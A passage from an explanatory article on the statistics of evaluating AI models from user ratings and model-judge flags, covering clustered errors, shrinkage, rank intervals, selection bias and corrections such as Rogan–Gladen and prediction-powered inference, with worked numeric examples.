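Ten ratings from one person contain less information than ten ratings from ten people, because a generous user tends to approve of everything. If each user leaves m ratings, and two ratings from the same user have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is larger than the usual formula implies by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

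If 1,000 users leave ten ratings each and the correlation between ratings from the same user (ρ) is 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so the 10,000 ratings are as precise as about 3,600 independent ones. The margin of error grows by the square root of 2.8, from 0.7 to 1.2 points. More ratings from the same 1,000 users could not bring it below 1.0 point.

The problem gets worse when a few users leave most of the ratings. Suppose 5,000 users leave one rating each and 50 users leave 100 each. Half of the ratings then come from people who left 100, so m has to be averaged over ratings instead of users, which makes it 50.5. The design effect is 10.9 and the margin is 2.3 points. Averaging over users would make m about two and give a design effect of 1.2, which is far too low.

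Clustered standard errors handle uneven groups without an estimate of ρ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends them for tests of language models in which several questions belong together. For thumbs ratings, let s be 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down, and let s̄ be the average. Then

clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum includes every pair of different ratings from the same user twice. If a user's ratings tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

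In Miller's examples, the adjustment was often large. For DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, it tripled the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. For MGSM, which asks each of 250 maths questions in ten languages, it raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. The MGSM increase implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same question, so the 0.2 in the example is not extreme.

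The bootstrap can also account for grouping if it draws whole users, with all their ratings, instead of single ratings. It shouldn't then redraw ratings within each user. In Indeed's simulation, where each group was five model runs on the same input, that extra step made the intervals about 30% wider than necessary. Resampling by user requires many users, because earlier research that Indeed cites found that the method understated the variance when there were few groups. *evalci* (2026) provides software for clustered and paired comparisons of language models.

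Repeated ratings from the same person probably matter less for Bing Copilot's published ratings than for a small product's complete log, because few people are likely to appear many times in a random sample from nine months of use.

### Why the best and worst look too extreme

Suppose 100 work activities all have a true completion rate of 85%, and a company has 300 conversations for each. By chance alone, the highest-scoring activity would score about 90% and the lowest about 80%. The top 15 would average about 88%. If the company measured again with new conversations, different activities would probably score highest and lowest.

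Real activities do differ, but those at the top of a list are still likely to have had some good luck. Shrinkage corrects for this by moving each observed rate towards the mean:

adjusted rate = w × observed rate + (1 − w) × mean

w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true rates across activities. An analyst can estimate τ² by subtracting the average sampling variance from the variance of the observed rates. If the observed rates have a variance of 36 squared percentage points and the average sampling variance is 11, τ² is 25 and τ is 5 percentage points. The next table applies the formula to a small activity and a large one, assuming a mean of 85% and independent ratings.

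| | Small activity | Large activity |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 50 | 2,000 |
| Observed positive share | 96% | 92% |
| Standard error | 5.0 points | 0.8 points |
| Weight on the observed share (w) | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Adjusted share | 90.4% | 91.8% |

Shrinkage moves the small activity's score halfway to the mean, which puts it below the large activity's score. If the small activity really is exceptional, shrinkage understates how good it is. The score for a rarely used design activity should move towards the average for design rather than the average for all work, because design scores lower and the overall average would hide some of that weakness.

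Tomlinson and colleagues used a cut-off of roughly 1,000 rated conversations, which limits the role of luck. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, shrinkage would move an activity with that many ratings less than a tenth of the way to the mean. Small samples therefore do not explain the broad contrast between writing and design, although they may explain the order of neighbouring activities.

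A confidence interval for a rank shows how uncertain an activity's place in the order is. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) describes software that calculates intervals for the differences between activities, wide enough that all of them contain the true differences at once in 95% of samples. The software then counts how many activities are clearly better than a given one and how many are clearly worse. If two of 20 activities are clearly better and five are clearly worse, the activity ranks somewhere from 3rd to 15th.

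In the next example, each activity has 1,000 independent ratings, so two activities have to differ by about 4 to 5 points before their order is clear.

| Activity | Positive feedback share | Observed rank | 95% interval for rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing text | 90% | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Researching health | 88% | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Comparing products | 87% | 3 | 1 to 3 |
| Calculating financial data | 80% | 4 | 4 to 5 |
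| Designing displays | 78% | 5 | 4 to 5 |

These intervals use Tukey's test for comparing many averages, which *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018) adapts to ranks. Chetverikov and colleagues' method also works when the estimates are correlated, as they are when one conversation counts towards several activities. The software can list every activity that might belong in the true top 15, which is usually more than 15 activities.

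### The error that more ratings can't reduce

Clustering and luck matter less as a company collects ratings from more users, but selection bias doesn't. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows that the error of any sample average is the product of three terms:

error = r × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

For thumbs ratings, f is the share of conversations with a rating, σ is the standard deviation of satisfaction across all conversations, and r is the correlation between whether the user is satisfied and whether they leave a rating. The equation is exact for any sample, random or not, if the ratings record satisfaction correctly.

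Suppose the 10,000 ratings come from 500,000 conversations, so f is 2% and the middle term is 7. If users were satisfied in 80% of all conversations, σ is 0.4 and the 5-point error requires an r of only 0.018. An r of that size arises when satisfied users are about 1.4 times as likely to rate as dissatisfied ones.

If the product grows tenfold and users' habits stay the same, f, r and σ don't change, so the error is still 5 points. But the margin of error shrinks from 0.7 to 0.2 points, so the company becomes more confident in a wrong answer. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

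A random sample has no such bias, so a much smaller one can be just as accurate. Its expected squared error is σ²/n, which equals the squared bias when n = σ²/bias². The table shows this n for the 10,000 volunteered ratings, ignoring their small sampling error.

| True satisfaction | Bias of the 85% figure | r | Random sample with the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 1 point | 0.004 | 1,344 |
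| 83% | 2 points | 0.008 | 353 |
| 80% | 5 points | 0.018 | 64 |
| 75% | 10 points | 0.033 | 19 |

If volunteered ratings have a 5-point bias, a survey of 65 randomly chosen conversations would therefore be more accurate than 10,000 volunteered ratings, provided every user answered. In practice many would not, which could bias the survey too. If 200 users were asked and 120 replied, the survey would still be more accurate as long as its own bias was below about 3.4 points.

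Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. He estimates from a large survey that the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it was about −0.005. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be only as accurate as those from a random sample of about 400.

A company can't calculate r from ratings alone, so without a random survey it has to assume a range for the bias. *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, includes the argument that error bars should show total error, not just sampling error. If the company thinks its ratings overstate satisfaction by 0 to 5 points, it should report an interval of 79.3% to 85.7% instead of 84.3% to 85.7%.

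### Uncertainty about the completion flag

Completion flags avoid the selection bias of ratings, but they misclassify some conversations. In the earlier example, a flag with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.40 turned a true completion rate of 60% into an observed 81%. With 10,000 flagged conversations, the usual confidence interval would be 81% ± 0.8 points, which is far from the true rate.

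The Rogan–Gladen correction recovers the 60%, but sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a small graded sample. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include that uncertainty in the interval. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate θ is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

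Here p is the observed rate among n flagged conversations. The specificity q₀ comes from m₀ graded failures and the sensitivity q₁ from m₁ graded successes. If experts have graded 100 of each, the corrected interval is 60% ± 13 points. Flagging a million more conversations would barely narrow it, because almost all the uncertainty comes from estimating q₀ and q₁ with only 200 grades.

In Lee and colleagues' simulations, intervals based on a judge's raw verdicts almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of that rate where the judge's errors canceled out. The corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time.

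If experts graded 200 random conversations and the company ignored the flags, the margin would be about 7 points, roughly half as large. Lee and colleagues found the same problem with real model judges. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, none of the seven models they tested would give a more precise result than using the same number of human labels directly. GPT-4.1-mini would give a more precise result on AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons, so the value of a model judge depends on the task.

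### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference usually makes better use of the grades. It has three steps:

1. Calculate the average of the cheap flags over a large sample.
2. Have experts grade a small random sample of the same kind of conversations, and calculate the average gap between flag and grade.
3. Subtract that gap from the average in step 1.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the variance for yes-or-no labels. It is the sum of p(1 − p)/n, where n is the number of flags, and v/m, where v is the variance of the gap between flag and grade and m is the number of graded conversations. To get v, subtract the square of the average gap from the share of conversations in which flag and grade disagree.

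Suppose a company flags 10,000 writing and 10,000 data analysis conversations, and experts grade 300 of each.

| | Writing | Data analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged complete, of 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| Flagged complete, of the 300 graded | 270 (90%) | 252 (84%) |
| Passed by experts, of 300 | 258 (86%) | 177 (59%) |
| Wrongly flagged complete | 18 | 84 |
| Wrongly flagged not complete | 6 | 9 |
| Average gap between flag and grade | 4 points | 25 points |
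| Corrected completion rate | 84% ± 3.2 | 60% ± 5.7 |
| Margin from the 300 grades alone | 3.9 | 5.6 |

For writing, the flags and grades disagree in 24 of 300 conversations, or 8%. The variance of the gap is 0.08 − 0.04², or 0.0784. Dividing this by 300, adding 0.88 × 0.12 / 10,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.65 points and a margin of error of 3.2 points.

Writing leads data analysis by only 3 points according to the flags, but by 24 points, plus or minus 6.5, after correction. Applying the same correction to both kinds of work would have left the lead at 3 points. The flags improve the estimate for writing because they show that the 300 graded conversations were slightly easier than the full 10,000: 90% of the graded conversations were flagged complete, compared with 88% of the full set. For data analysis, the flags are so inaccurate that including them makes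 the interval slightly wider than it would be with the grades alone.

A refinement called PPI++ avoids that loss by starting from the experts' pass rate and giving the flags only as much weight as they deserve:

corrected rate = pass rate among graded + λ × (flag rate in large sample − flag rate among graded)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the flags. For data analysis, the best λ is about 0.47, which gives 59.5% ± 5.2 points. With the same grades, the Rogan–Gladen correction would have a margin of about 14 points. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples, prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than that correction.

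Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction anyway, because it can work even when the graded sample has a different success rate from the conversations of interest, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Prediction-powered inference would usually be biased in that case, because the average gap tends to change with the success rate. The success rates may differ when privacy rules prevent random grading, as they did when Anthropic checked Claude's verdicts. A company should use PPI++ if it can grade conversations at random. Otherwise it should doubt both corrections, because a judge may also make different errors in the conversations that people are allowed to read.

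### Tests of corrected scores

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when two models share the same correction. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered maths and biology questions with known solutions, and model judges marked their answers. Gemma's true lead in biology was 4.8 points. The table shows its lead according to one judge, Mistral Large.

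| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared correction | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate corrections | −0.2 points | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate corrections | 14.9 points | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction made the result worse because the judge was much better at marking Qwen's answers than Gemma's. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. A value of 0 means the verdicts carry no information. PPI++ put the right model ahead but greatly overstated its lead. In maths, where the judge was more reliable and the models were almost equal, the PPI++ interval included the true difference, while the raw verdicts and the shared correction wrongly put Qwen ahead.

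Fiedler compared two models, but using the same correction for different kinds of work carries the same risk. He recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each group, with intervals, and making weaker claims when they are low or differ between groups. His questions had known correct answers, but for real work these methods treat experts' grades as the truth. If experts are stricter about data analysis than about writing, the corrected gap will include that difference.

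Other researchers calculate intervals for the score of a single piece of work. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses conformal prediction, which measures how far a judge's past scores were from human ones. Suppose a judge was within one point of the human score for 90% of earlier letters, on a scale from 1 to 5. If it gives a new letter a 4, the interval is 3 to 5. Such intervals should contain the human score about 90% of the time, provided the new letters resemble the old ones. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) extends the approach to several judges. A company can use wide intervals to decide which letters to send to a person, but they aren't margins of error for the average score of all letters.
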